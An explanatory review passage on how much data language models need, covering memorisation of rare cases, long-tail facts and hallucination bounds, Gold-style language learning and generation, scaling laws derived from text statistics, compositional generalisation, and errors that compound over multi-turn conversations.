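Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that ignoring cases that occur only once in the training data can make a model less accurate on new data, even though any one of them might be a fluke. By his definition, a learning algorithm memorises an example's label if the trained model gives that label, but a model trained without the example probably would not.

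In Feldman's model, the data come from a mixture of subpopulations, such as questions about different medicines, some much rarer than others. If a medicine comes up once in training, the learner can't tell whether it is so rare that it will never come up again or just common enough to be worth remembering. When the distribution has a long tail, enough of these cases come up again that the learner has to memorise them to get close to the best possible accuracy.

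Suppose that in the sample of a million utterances, 100,000 different utterances occur exactly twice, making up 200,000 of the million. An utterance removed at random then has a 20 percent chance of occurring exactly once among the rest. By the same reasoning as before, the utterances that occur once in the full sample will make up about 20 percent of future ones. A learner that discards them as noise loses its only direct evidence for that share of what callers will say, in addition to the 40 percent that doesn't appear in the sample.

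The argument holds only if rare subpopulations together make up a substantial share of the data, for example the 5 to 10 percent given in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025). Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image collections and found that memorised examples improved accuracy on new images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found support for the theory in language tasks.

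But not all memorisation is useful. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorisation by how well a network can recall random labels attached to its training examples. These scores did not correlate with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores, and the paper concludes that less memorisation and better generalisation are not directly linked. This is compatible with Feldman's argument, because that argument concerns the correct labels of rare cases and gives no reason to memorise random ones.

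### Facts that appear in few documents

How well a language model recalls a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this with trivia questions such as which city Dante was born in. For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer (Dante and Florence in this example). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000.

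The count is rough, because in a sample of 300 questions only a third of the matching documents contained enough information to answer the question. People who had the relevant background text did best on the questions about obscure facts, which suggests that those questions are not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents that matched a selection of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many matching documents, which suggests that the documents themselves improve accuracy.

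Larger models did better, but if the trend continued, BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times its size, to match people on facts covered by fewer than 100 documents. Kandpal and colleagues did not expect more web text to help much either, because the collections they compared mostly covered any given fact about equally well.

These results describe models from 2022, and the extrapolation changed only model size. Training sets then contained hundreds of billions of tokens, and Qwen3's contained roughly a hundred times as many, at 36 trillion. But the gap between common and rare facts has remained through several generations of models. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found it in GPT-4, whose accuracy fell steadily from popular subjects to obscure ones. In their survey of later work, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia say that scaling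 has improved average performance but that failures on rare and specialised knowledge persist.

Another remedy is to let the model look facts up. When Kandpal and colleagues added three paragraphs from a Wikipedia search to each question, accuracy rose at every level of rarity, and most for rare facts. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The model can then read the fact instead of recalling it, as it can when the prompt includes the dentist's current hours.

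### Rare facts and hallucination

A language model that has not learned a fact may instead produce a plausible but false statement, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Birthdays are arbitrary facts, like the entries in a telephone directory. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues connect the error rate to the Good–Turing estimate. Their result concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as chatbots. Let *N* be the number of training examples, each a question with either the true answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by *N*. If each question has |*E*|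 possible wrong answers, then with probability at least 99 percent,

$$\text{error rate} \geq sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model gives answers to which it assigns more than a certain probability with how often those answers occur in the training data. Ordinary training on cross-entropy loss tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce the loss.

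For 100 million birthday examples with a singleton rate of 20 percent, |*E*| is 364 and the two middle terms total about 2 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore be wrong at least 18 percent of the time. The bound is nearly tight, since Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model whose error rate in this case is at most about 20 percent. An earlier version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out questions and the option of saying "I don't know".

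The singleton rate estimates how often a question will concern a birthday that is absent from the training data. A calibrated model has to state birthdays about as often as they appear in the training text, even when it has no information about the person, and such guesses are wrong 364 times out of 365.

A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. They argue that chatbots still guess because most tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess had a better expected score. They propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more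 than 90 percent sure.

The theorem does not apply to everything new in a conversation. "Can my neighbour's goat eat the cardboard from a packet of aspirin?" is probably a new sentence, but answering it takes only familiar rules of language and general knowledge about goats, cardboard and aspirin. "When is Mrs Hargreaves's birthday?" is an ordinary question, but a model can answer it reliably only if it has seen the date in training or can find it elsewhere. Language models rarely misspell words, even in sentences nobody has written before, yet they get obscure birthdays wrong.

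How often a model will lack information it needs therefore depends on how much of a conversation requires arbitrary facts, and on whether those facts are in the training data, earlier in the conversation or in a source the model can search.

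## How shared structure lets finite data cover new combinations

Familiar rules are enough to answer the question about the goat and the aspirin packet, but a learner has to learn those rules from a finite number of sentences. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied when this is possible. They began with the problem of learning which strings of words belong to a language, which is simpler than conversation.

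### Identifying a language and generating from it

In a 1967 paper, E. Mark Gold treated a language as a set of strings. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is correct. It sees the strings of that language one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every string, and guesses the language after each one. The learner identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, its guesses are correct and no longer change. According to Gold's abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, no learner can do this even when the candidates are just the regular languages, which finite automata can recognise. A learner that is also told which strings are not in the language can do it for much richer classes of languages.

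A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. The first candidate language contains only "it was good" and "it was very good". The second also allows "it was very very good", the third allows up to three "very"s, and so on, while one last candidate allows any number. A speaker who wants to defeat the learner uses only sentences from the first language until the learner settles on it, then adds the extra sentence from the second language and waits again, repeating this for each language in turn. If the learner never settles on the current language, the speaker never moves on, and the learner has failed. If the learner keeps up with every step, it changes its guess forever and never identifies the unlimited language, which is the one the speaker has been using. If the learner jumps to the unlimited language at some stage, it is wrong if the speaker never adds another "very". *Gold's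 Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) proves the general result in this way for any endless chain of languages that each contain the one before, plus the language that combines them all.

Johnson also corrects a common misreading of Gold's theorem, which concerns how the candidate languages relate to one another, not how complex each one is. If the list has only one language, the learner can name it immediately, however complex its grammar. If the list is infinite but no two languages on it share a sentence, the learner can identify the right one from a single sentence. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that a language is unlearnable because its sentences are endlessly varied.

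The theorem also requires the learner to succeed for every possible order of sentences, including one chosen to mislead. If sentences instead arrive at random, the absence of one kind of sentence is evidence against languages where that kind is common. Suppose one in ten sentences in the true language had more than two "very"s. The chance that 100 random sentences would include none of them is about 1 in 38,000, so a learner that has seen none can reasonably rule that language out. James Horning used probabilities this way in an early thesis, which *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* describes as the usual source for the claim that a learner can acquire context-free grammars with probabilities attached. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) goes further, showing that if a computable probability model produces the sentences, an algorithm exists that will almost surely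 identify that exact model from valid sentences alone. Like Solomonoff's predictor, the algorithm is not guaranteed to do so in a reasonable time.

A speaker can use a language without identifying it. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's hostile speaker but changed the learner's task. The learner has to produce a string after each example, and it succeeds if from some point on all its strings are valid and unseen. They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list of infinite languages, including lists for which identification is impossible.

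Arithmetic progressions show why generating is easier than identifying. In this example, the candidates are all the evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers that continue upward forever, some with a lowest number and some without. A learner that has seen 3 and 9 can't tell whether the spacing is 1, 2, 3 or 6. But every candidate that contains both numbers also contains 15, 21 and 27, so the learner can safely generate those. Identification fails because the speaker can always reveal a lower number later, so the learner never finds out whether there is a lowest one.

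*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises the general algorithm. After *n* examples, it takes the candidate languages that contain every example so far and forms a chain in which each language lies inside the one before. It then picks an unseen string from the last language in the chain that is among the first *n* candidates on the list. Once *n* is large enough, the true language is in the chain and every later language in the chain is a subset of it, so the string is valid.

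The guarantee is stronger when the list of candidates is finite. A number of examples fixed in advance is then enough for the learner to keep producing valid new strings indefinitely. Identifying the correct candidate may have no such number, even when there are only two candidates. For example, if the candidates are all strings and all strings of even length, any number of even-length strings fits both.

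Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their main result to prompts, where the speaker supplies the start of a string and the learner has to complete it. The strings could be whole conversations, and the language the set of acceptable ones. Their theorem then counts against the claim that endless variety rules out producing good conversation from examples, since it requires no probabilities and no limit on the number of strings. However, it requires the true set to be on the learner's list of candidates and every example to be acceptable, and not all real transcripts are. For infinite lists, it also doesn't limit how long learning takes, so a learner could produce bad replies for a very long time before it succeeds.

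### Validity and breadth

Such a learner may produce valid output with little variety. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids invalid strings by restricting its output to smaller and smaller subsets of the language. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) notes that the strings it produces can have density zero, meaning that they make up a vanishing share of the language. Similarly, a pharmacy assistant that answered every question with "Please ask the pharmacist" would give valid replies but leave out nearly all the other valid ones.

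Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that the conflict is hard to avoid even when the examples are random. They say a generator has breadth if, given enough examples, it can eventually produce every valid string it has not seen. For most lists of candidate languages, no generator in a large class that includes next-token predictors can have breadth without also producing invalid strings. This result is closely linked to Gold's theorem, because a generator that could produce all the valid strings and nothing else would in effect have identified the language. If the generator is also given examples of invalid strings, the conflict disappears for every countable list. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that the feedback chatbots get in later training, when people or programs mark some replies as bad, may help for this reason.

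Covering every string is a severe standard, but a milder one is often achievable. When the strings of a language are ranked by importance, a generator's lower density is the share of the first *n* strings that it eventually produces, taken at its worst as *n* grows. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, report from their earlier work that a generator can always reach a lower density of one half while eventually producing only valid strings. No generator can guarantee more, because strings the speaker has already revealed don't count as new, and the speaker can compete with the generator to produce the highest-ranked strings first. A generator that produces three strings for each example can reach three quarters. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) covers speakers who reveal only part of the language. If that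 part has density 60 percent, the best guarantee is 30 percent.

A generator could produce half of all useful pharmacy answers but none about eye drops. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure coverage within every large region of the language. They place strings along a line or in a space of several dimensions, much as language models place texts with similar meanings near each other. For some lists of candidate languages, the guaranteed coverage is then zero. In two or more dimensions, a generator that does as well as possible for one candidate language may have to do worse for another, so its designer has to choose which to favour. These results show that a generator can produce only good replies without producing every kind of good reply. They describe worst cases with a hostile speaker, and don't predict how much of English a chatbot covers.

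### Learning a layered grammar

None of these theorems gives a realistic number of examples. To get one, researchers need a specific kind of structure, so Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) invented an artificial grammar called the random hierarchy model in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*.

The grammar starts from a label, such as "wants to cancel". The label can turn into any of *m* groups of *s* high-level features, and all *m* groups mean the same thing. Each of those features can turn into any of *m* equivalent groups of *s* lower-level features, and so on for *L* levels. The input is the bottom row, which has *d* = *s*ᴸ symbols. The computer picks the rules at random, with the restriction that no group has two meanings. The learner sees only bottom rows and their labels, and has to predict the labels of new rows.

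With *n*_c labels, the number of different inputs is

$$n_c\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$$

which grows exponentially with the length *d*. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks learned the task from about

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L = n_c\, d^{\,\ln m/\ln s}$$

examples, which grows only as a power of the length. Take eight labels, eight symbols at each level, *m* = 8, *s* = 2 and five levels. The inputs are then all the strings of 32 symbols, about 8 × 10²⁸ of them, and the formula gives 262,144 examples. Doubling the length to 64 adds a level and so multiplies the examples by eight, to about 2.1 million. The number of possible inputs goes up to about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

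The saving comes from synonyms, which are pairs of neighbouring symbols that have the same meaning and so occur equally often with each label. A learner that detects this can replace synonymous pairs with the same new symbol, which halves the length of the input when *s* = 2. Repeating this with the new symbols leaves only the label after *L* rounds. Cagnetta and colleagues tested whether deep networks do something similar by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring how much the networks' internal activity changed. The swaps stopped affecting the activity at about the number of examples at which the networks learned the task. The correlations between small groups of symbols and the label also became strong enough to detect at that point.

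Depth alone did not reduce the number of examples needed. Two-layer networks and deep networks trained in a "lazy" way, which leaves their internal features almost unchanged, both needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs. The task is also far from smooth, because changing one symbol can change the label, as it can with "take it with alcohol". Layered structure can therefore overcome the curse of dimensionality even without smoothness.

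Those results were experimental, but Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, that a suitable deep network trained one layer at a time learns the grammar under mild conditions from close to *m*ᴸ examples. Their proof is for a network that already groups the symbols correctly, so part of the structure is built in. The claim that every shallow network needs exponentially many examples is still a conjecture. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that the data needed to predict the last token in a string also grows as a power of the string's length.

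Human language is messier than this grammar. Its phrases often have several meanings, as "it" did in the sentences about the salmon, and its sentences vary in structure. Researchers therefore have to measure how much data it takes to learn English.

### Predicting the learning curve from the text

Engineers have found that a language model's average loss on new text falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data as that amount grows, a regularity they call a scaling law. Hutter's memorising learner had a curve of the same shape because of rare cases. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the curve for language models from two properties of the text.

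One property is how much a longer context helps. Let *H*ₙ be the conditional entropy of the next token given the previous *n* tokens, and *H*_∞ the value it approaches as *n* grows. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that

$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

so a small γ means that distant words go on being useful for a long way back.

The other property is how quickly the link between two tokens weakens with distance. For every pair of tokens, such as "umbrella" and "rain", they compare how often the two occur *n* places apart with how often they would if the tokens were unrelated. This gives a table of differences, and its largest singular value measures the strongest pattern in it. They assume that this strength falls as

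$$\|C(n)\| \propto n^{-\beta}$$

A finite training set measures these differences with some random error. With *P* training tokens the error is proportional to *P*^(−1/2), as it is in an opinion poll. A model can start to use tokens *n* places back only when the pattern at that distance is larger than the error. The greatest usable distance, *n*\*, is therefore where the two are about equal:

$$n^{-\beta} \approx P^{-1/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^*(P) \approx P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

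If the model makes good use of everything within that distance and nothing beyond it, its loss is close to the conditional entropy at *n*\*. Substituting gives

$$L(P) - H_\infty \approx n^*(P)^{-\gamma} \approx P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The formula applies only if the model makes good use of the words within reach. If the model is slow to learn from them, that slower rate determines the learning curve. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this in shallow networks and in models that count word sequences. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, they found that their deep models improved fast enough for the formula to apply.

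They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained many transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on different amounts of text from each collection. The last column of the table gives 95 percent intervals calculated from the first five points of the measured curves.

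| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | Measured exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.177 to 0.195 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.132 to 0.155 |

The agreement is good, especially as nobody adjusted the formula to fit the curves. With all 12 points of the TinyStories curve, the measured range drops to 0.149–0.175, which only just overlaps the prediction. Some drift is expected once the usable distance gets close to the longest context the models accept. The theory also predicts that the curves for different context lengths will coincide after rescaling, and they did. One exception was a LLaMA-style model, a variant of the transformer, whose curves coincided best with a β of about 0.65, well below the measured value. Its overall loss still fell at the predicted rate.

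In TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data, because the data needed grows as *n*^(2β). That increase is modest, since doubling the context squares the number of possible contexts. Halving the excess loss takes much more data, about 42 times as much for TinyStories and 140 times as much for WikiText.

Those two multiples depend on how one separates the excess loss from the floor, which is the loss that no amount of data can remove. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted their overall curves as straight lines on logarithmic scales, without subtracting a floor. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn that leaving out the floor can make an exponent less than half its correct value. With a floor, they got a data exponent of about 0.5 for small transformers trained on web text, so halving the excess takes only four times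 as much data.

Barkeshli and colleagues also question where scaling laws come from. They trained transformers on random walks through a random network of about 8,000 points, in which each step depends only on the current point. Neither the network nor the walks contain any power laws, but the loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. A power-law learning curve is therefore weak evidence for power laws in the text. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory has better support from its approximately correct exponents for two different collections of text. That support is weaker than it would be if they had estimated γ from the text alone, but counting long word sequences is impractical, so they used the losses of trained models.

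Both collections are also small by current standards. The usable context in the experiments was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while today's models accept more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions. The theory concerns the average loss on more text from the same source, so we can't use it to predict whether a model will handle one particular lethal question, or what happens when the deployment distribution changes.

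### Commands and long multiplication

A model's average loss can fall without the model learning to combine familiar parts in new ways. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this ability in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018) with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands and the actions they call for, such as "jump twice" and JUMP JUMP. When they trained recurrent networks on a random 80 percent of the commands, the best got 99.8 percent of the rest right. They then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on all kinds of longer commands with other verbs. These networks had seen "walk twice" and "look twice", but on longer commands with "jump", the best was right only about 1 percent of the time.

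Both experiments used the same grammar. In the random split, every word appeared in many different settings during training. In the other split, "jump twice" could never appear in training, and the examples fit the rule that "jump" always stands alone.

Later methods closed the gap. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues had an OpenAI model break each command into simpler ones and solve those in order. With 14 worked examples in its prompt, the model got at least 99 percent right on every version of SCAN, including one with longer outputs than the examples. This doesn't show that the original training sets were enough, because the model also relied on the intermediate steps and on the huge amounts of text and code it had already trained on.

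Long multiplication has a similar history. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported that GPT-4, when asked for the answer directly, solved 59 percent of problems with two three-digit numbers and practically none with two five-digit numbers. They argued that transformers match fragments of calculations from training instead of learning the general procedure. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a far smaller model from 2019, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy. They began with examples that showed the working and gradually removed it. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), Sean McLeish and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 20 digits, marking each digit with its position in the number. The models reached 99 percent accuracy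 when adding 100-digit numbers.

Making the shared steps easier to find fixed each of the earlier failures, so those failures were not limits on what a transformer can learn from finite data. Ren and colleagues make the same point about their artificial grammar, which is easy to learn for anyone who can see the intermediate symbols.

Builders of dialogue systems used to supply the structure by hand. Eshghi, Shalyminov and Lemon (2017), in *Bootstrapping incremental dialogue systems from minimal data*, combined a grammar of dialogue with five example conversations about finding a restaurant. The resulting system could process 74 percent of a standard set of such conversations, and 65 percent of a harder version in which callers hesitate, start again or correct themselves, as in "with french oh no spanish food". A rival system without a grammar had scored 100 percent on the standard set after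 training on 1,000 conversations, but it did very badly on the hesitations and corrections. Five conversations were enough because the grammar already contained a great deal of linguistics. Eshghi and colleagues accept that a system still has to learn from data which words mean the same thing in a given business.

### Counting combinations of skills

Open-ended writing has no answer key like SCAN's, so researchers have used counting to show that a model combines skills in new ways. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, 2023) treats a piece of text as using several skills at once, such as irony, arithmetic or knowledge of cats. With 1,000 skills there are about 8 × 10¹² sets of five. If the training data has 10¹¹ short passages and each illustrates one set, the data covers at most 1.2 percent of the sets. A model that can handle 10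 percent of them must therefore be combining skills in ways it has not seen.

Arora and Goyal also argue that scaling laws make such combinations likely. If texts mix skills at random, a model can't reduce its average loss much without getting better at the mixtures. Roughly, when its error rate on single skills halves, it can combine twice as many skills at the same rate of success. The argument depends heavily on the assumption of random mixing, but real texts put some skills together far more often than others.

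Dingli Yu and colleagues turned the idea into a test, *Skill-Mix* (2023). The model must write a few sentences on a randomly chosen topic using *k* randomly chosen skills, for instance a short text about gardening with a metaphor, a red herring and an example of self-serving bias. With 100 skills and 100 topics, there are about 7.5 billion possible tasks for *k* = 5. GPT-4 did reasonably well at *k* = 5.

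Such a task is more likely to be new if its skills and topic are rare. Suppose each skill and each topic appears in 1 percent of passages, independently of the others. A given combination of five skills and a topic would then appear in one passage in 10¹², so about 90 percent of the combinations would be missing from a training set of 10¹¹ passages. Fewer would be missing if the skills tend to occur together. On this argument, GPT-4 very likely produced some new combinations, but we can't tell which ones. Another limitation is that language models did most of the grading, with only spot checks by people.

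In a follow-up experiment, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Haoyu Zhao and colleagues gave smaller models further training on texts that combined two or three skills. The models got better at combining four or five skills. They also got better at combining skills that the researchers had left out of the further training, which suggests that they had learned something general about putting skills together.

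### How much generated text is new

A more direct check is to compare a model's output with its training data, as Thomas McCoy and colleagues did for GPT-2 and three other models in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021). The generated text was less novel than human writing in small details, such as which word depends on which, but at least as novel in overall sentence structure. The new text was usually grammatical, though it contradicted itself fairly often. The models also sometimes copied passages from the training data, in a few cases more than 1,000 words long.

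In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024), William Merrill, Noah Smith and Yanai Elazar later searched the whole training set of a family of larger models for word sequences that matched the models' text. For sequences of more than four tokens, the models' text was less novel than human writing, and the larger models' text was less novel than the smaller models'. Language models therefore do more than repeat their training text, but they reuse existing phrases more than people do. Counting new sequences doesn't measure whether a new sentence is good or show that a model has understood a rule.

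### Varied data and learned rules

A model that gives correct answers may have learned the rule or a shortcut that happens to work on the training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on a task where they could distinguish the rule from a shortcut. Each problem shows a pattern of three tokens, such as "dog cat dog" or "dog cat cat", followed by two new tokens, such as "cup pen". The right answer repeats "cup" after the first pattern and "pen" after the second.

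Li and Webb looked for the rule inside a model by changing its internal activity at the third token. They subtracted the average activity for one pattern and added the average for the other. If the model represents the pattern separately from the particular words, this change should make it give the other answer. Their "flip rate" is the share of problems where the answer changed in this way.

The flip rate was near zero after training on 200 different examples and 100 percent after training on 100,000. Variety also mattered. With only two patterns to learn, the flip rate was 5 percent for a vocabulary of 100 tokens and close to 100 percent for 500 or more. Increasing the number of patterns to ten raised the flip rate for the 100-token vocabulary from 5 to 95 percent. Models with small vocabularies did eventually develop the rule if training continued long after they were getting the answers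 right.

Li and Webb then made some tokens appear only in the first role during training and others only in the second, so the models could use a token's identity as a shortcut to its role. When every token had a fixed role, the models still scored almost perfectly on new problems of the same kind, but the flip rate fell from 98 percent to near zero. When Li and Webb swapped the roles at test time, models with the small vocabulary and fixed roles failed, while models with larger vocabularies did well.

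The results were much the same for modified transformers and for a plain multilayer perceptron, a simpler kind of network without the transformer's attention mechanism. Li and Webb conclude that the diversity of the data matters more than the architecture. Their task is tiny compared with conversation, but variety helped in these experiments because it made memorised associations unreliable and left the rule easier to learn. Landgrebe and Smith, by contrast, treat variety as a problem, something that a dataset has to exhaust.

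### When combining parts fails

A learner can get a new combination wrong even when it has seen all the parts, because the examples may fit a narrower rule as well as the intended one. This happened with "jump" and with the tokens that had only one role.

The parts may also reveal nothing about the answer until all of them are known. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of certain switches on a large panel are up. A learner can't predict the lamp from any one switch, or from any group that leaves out a switch that matters. Ren and colleagues require each level of their grammar to show some correlation with the label because layer-by-layer training would otherwise have no signal to learn from. In most conversation, single parts are more informative than the switches. A caller who says "cancel" has given a strong clue, whatever the rest of the sentence contains.

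Some combinations follow no shared rule. A person who knows the words "kick" and "bucket" can't work out from them what "kick the bucket" means. Medicines are a more serious example, since two that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and 2,000 medicines form almost two million pairs. Many interactions follow from a common mechanism, so a model that has learned that two drugs both thin the blood can flag the pair even if it was not in the training data. Where no known mechanism explains an interaction, the model needs a record of that particular pair.

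## Errors that build up over a conversation and training on the model's own replies

Each reply a language model gives becomes part of the text it responds to next, so an early mistake can cause later ones. A model that has learned that two medicines are dangerous together may still give bad advice on the tenth turn of a call because it mistook the caller's "water tablets" for vitamins on the third. A model trained only on human dialogues learns from conversations in which people wrote both sides, but in use it writes one side itself. Its replies therefore shift the distribution of text it has to respond to as the conversation goes on. The shift is slight while its replies resemble human ones, but one strange reply can lead to a conversation unlike any in the training data.

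### Growth with the square of the length

Roboticists ran into this problem early. In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying recordings of an expert, such as a person driving a car. The recordings show the car in the middle of the road, so once the program drifts towards the verge, it has no example to follow. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much worse this can make the program perform, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result.

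Take a conversation of *T* turns with one right reply at each turn. Suppose that the model, given a human transcript up to turn *t*, gets that turn wrong with probability ε*ₜ*, and let ε be the average of these probabilities. Until its first mistake, the model's conversation is the same as the human one, so the probability that the first mistake comes at turn *t* is at most ε*ₜ*. At worst the model never recovers, and gets that turn and all later ones wrong, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

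$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\leq\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

If each mistake affected only its own turn, the expected number of mistakes per conversation would be *T*ε. For an error rate ε of 0.001 and *T* = 50 turns, that is 0.05, compared with 2.5 in the worst case.

The expected number of wrong turns reaches 2.5 only if all the risk falls on the first turn, so that 5 percent of conversations go wrong at once and stay wrong for 50 turns. If the risk is the same at every turn, the number is about 1.3. Ross and colleagues also cite an example in which a second error can cancel the first, as when a model keeps track of whether a lamp is on or off. The expected number is then about 1.2, which is still some 25 times the figure without compounding.

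Real callers make the worst case less likely, because they tend to object when the model gets something wrong. A caller who says "No, the water tablets are for my blood pressure" puts the conversation back on course, provided the model uses the correction.

### When the extra growth disappears

The square comes partly from measuring errors turn by turn. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) measures them over whole conversations instead. By the chain rule, the cross-entropy loss summed over a transcript is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole transcript, so training on it fits the distribution of whole conversations. Enough data then limits the share of conversations in which the model departs from the human at any point, and a departure can lose at most the conversation's full value.

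Let *R* be the most points a conversation can earn, |*H*| the number of candidate models and *n* the number of human conversations in the training set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected number of points lost compared with the human is at most

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the conversation does not appear in this bound. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates and 99 percent confidence, about 560,000 conversations are enough to keep the loss below 1 percent of *R*, whether they last five turns or 500. If a conversation has 50 turns, each worth a point, 1 percent of *R* is half a point per conversation.

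This result has four conditions. The human must always give the same reply to the same history, and one of the candidate models must reproduce the human's behaviour exactly. Training must use the cross-entropy loss. The model must also use the same parameters at every turn, as a transformer does. A separate rule for each turn would make ln|*H*| grow with the length of the conversation, which would restore the quadratic dependence on length.

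Language models meet the last two conditions, but people don't meet the first, since they answer "How was your weekend?" differently every time. Foster and colleagues prove that when a human chooses replies at random, the number of conversations needed to keep the total loss fixed can grow with the square of their length. The growth is only linear if no single reply changes the expected score for the rest of the conversation by more than a fixed amount. Small talk probably meets this requirement better than medical advice. The second condition, that some candidate is exactly right, is doubtful too. When it fails, the faster growth can return, depending on how one measures the mismatch.

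In experiments by Foster and colleagues, a simulated walking figure and a player of an Atari game did about equally well on short and long runs, but programs that had to close a string of open brackets in the right order did worse on longer strings. The researchers attribute the decline to the task itself, because the expert network also had to be more complex for longer strings. A long conversation may be more like the brackets than the walking, since there is more to keep track of.

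### What happens when users reveal a task bit by bit

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurements in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 tasks that are usually given to models as one complete instruction and split each into pieces. One task is to work out how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the conversational version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one further fact per turn. A model that answers as soon as it has the 60 and the 20, before the user mentions melting, will say three hours instead of the correct five.

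Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted six kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, elementary maths, describing tables and summarising documents. Their scores were on average 39 percent lower when they received the instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they received it whole. Models that got all the pieces at once, as a list, kept 95 percent of their performance with the whole instruction, so splitting the text was not the main cause of the drop.

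Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times in each setting to separate two kinds of loss. Aptitude is the score at the 90th percentile of the runs, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16 percent but unreliability rose by 112 percent. The models could usually still do the task on a good run, but two runs of the same conversation could end very differently. Removing the deliberate randomness from both the model and the simulated user made little difference. GPT-4o's gap was still about 30 points, compared with 3 when it received complete instructions.

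In another of their tests, the simulated user restated every fact in a final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6 percent on four of the tasks with this recap, compared with 59.1 percent without it. When given the same facts as a list with no earlier conversation, it scored 90.9 percent. The recap and the list both contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation probably caused the remaining 14-point gap.

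Translation showed no such loss. GPT-4o and its smaller version translated a German document about as well when the user supplied it two sentences at a time as when they received it whole, presumably because later sentences rarely change the translation of earlier ones. Spreading a task over several turns hurts performance most when a new fact changes the whole answer.

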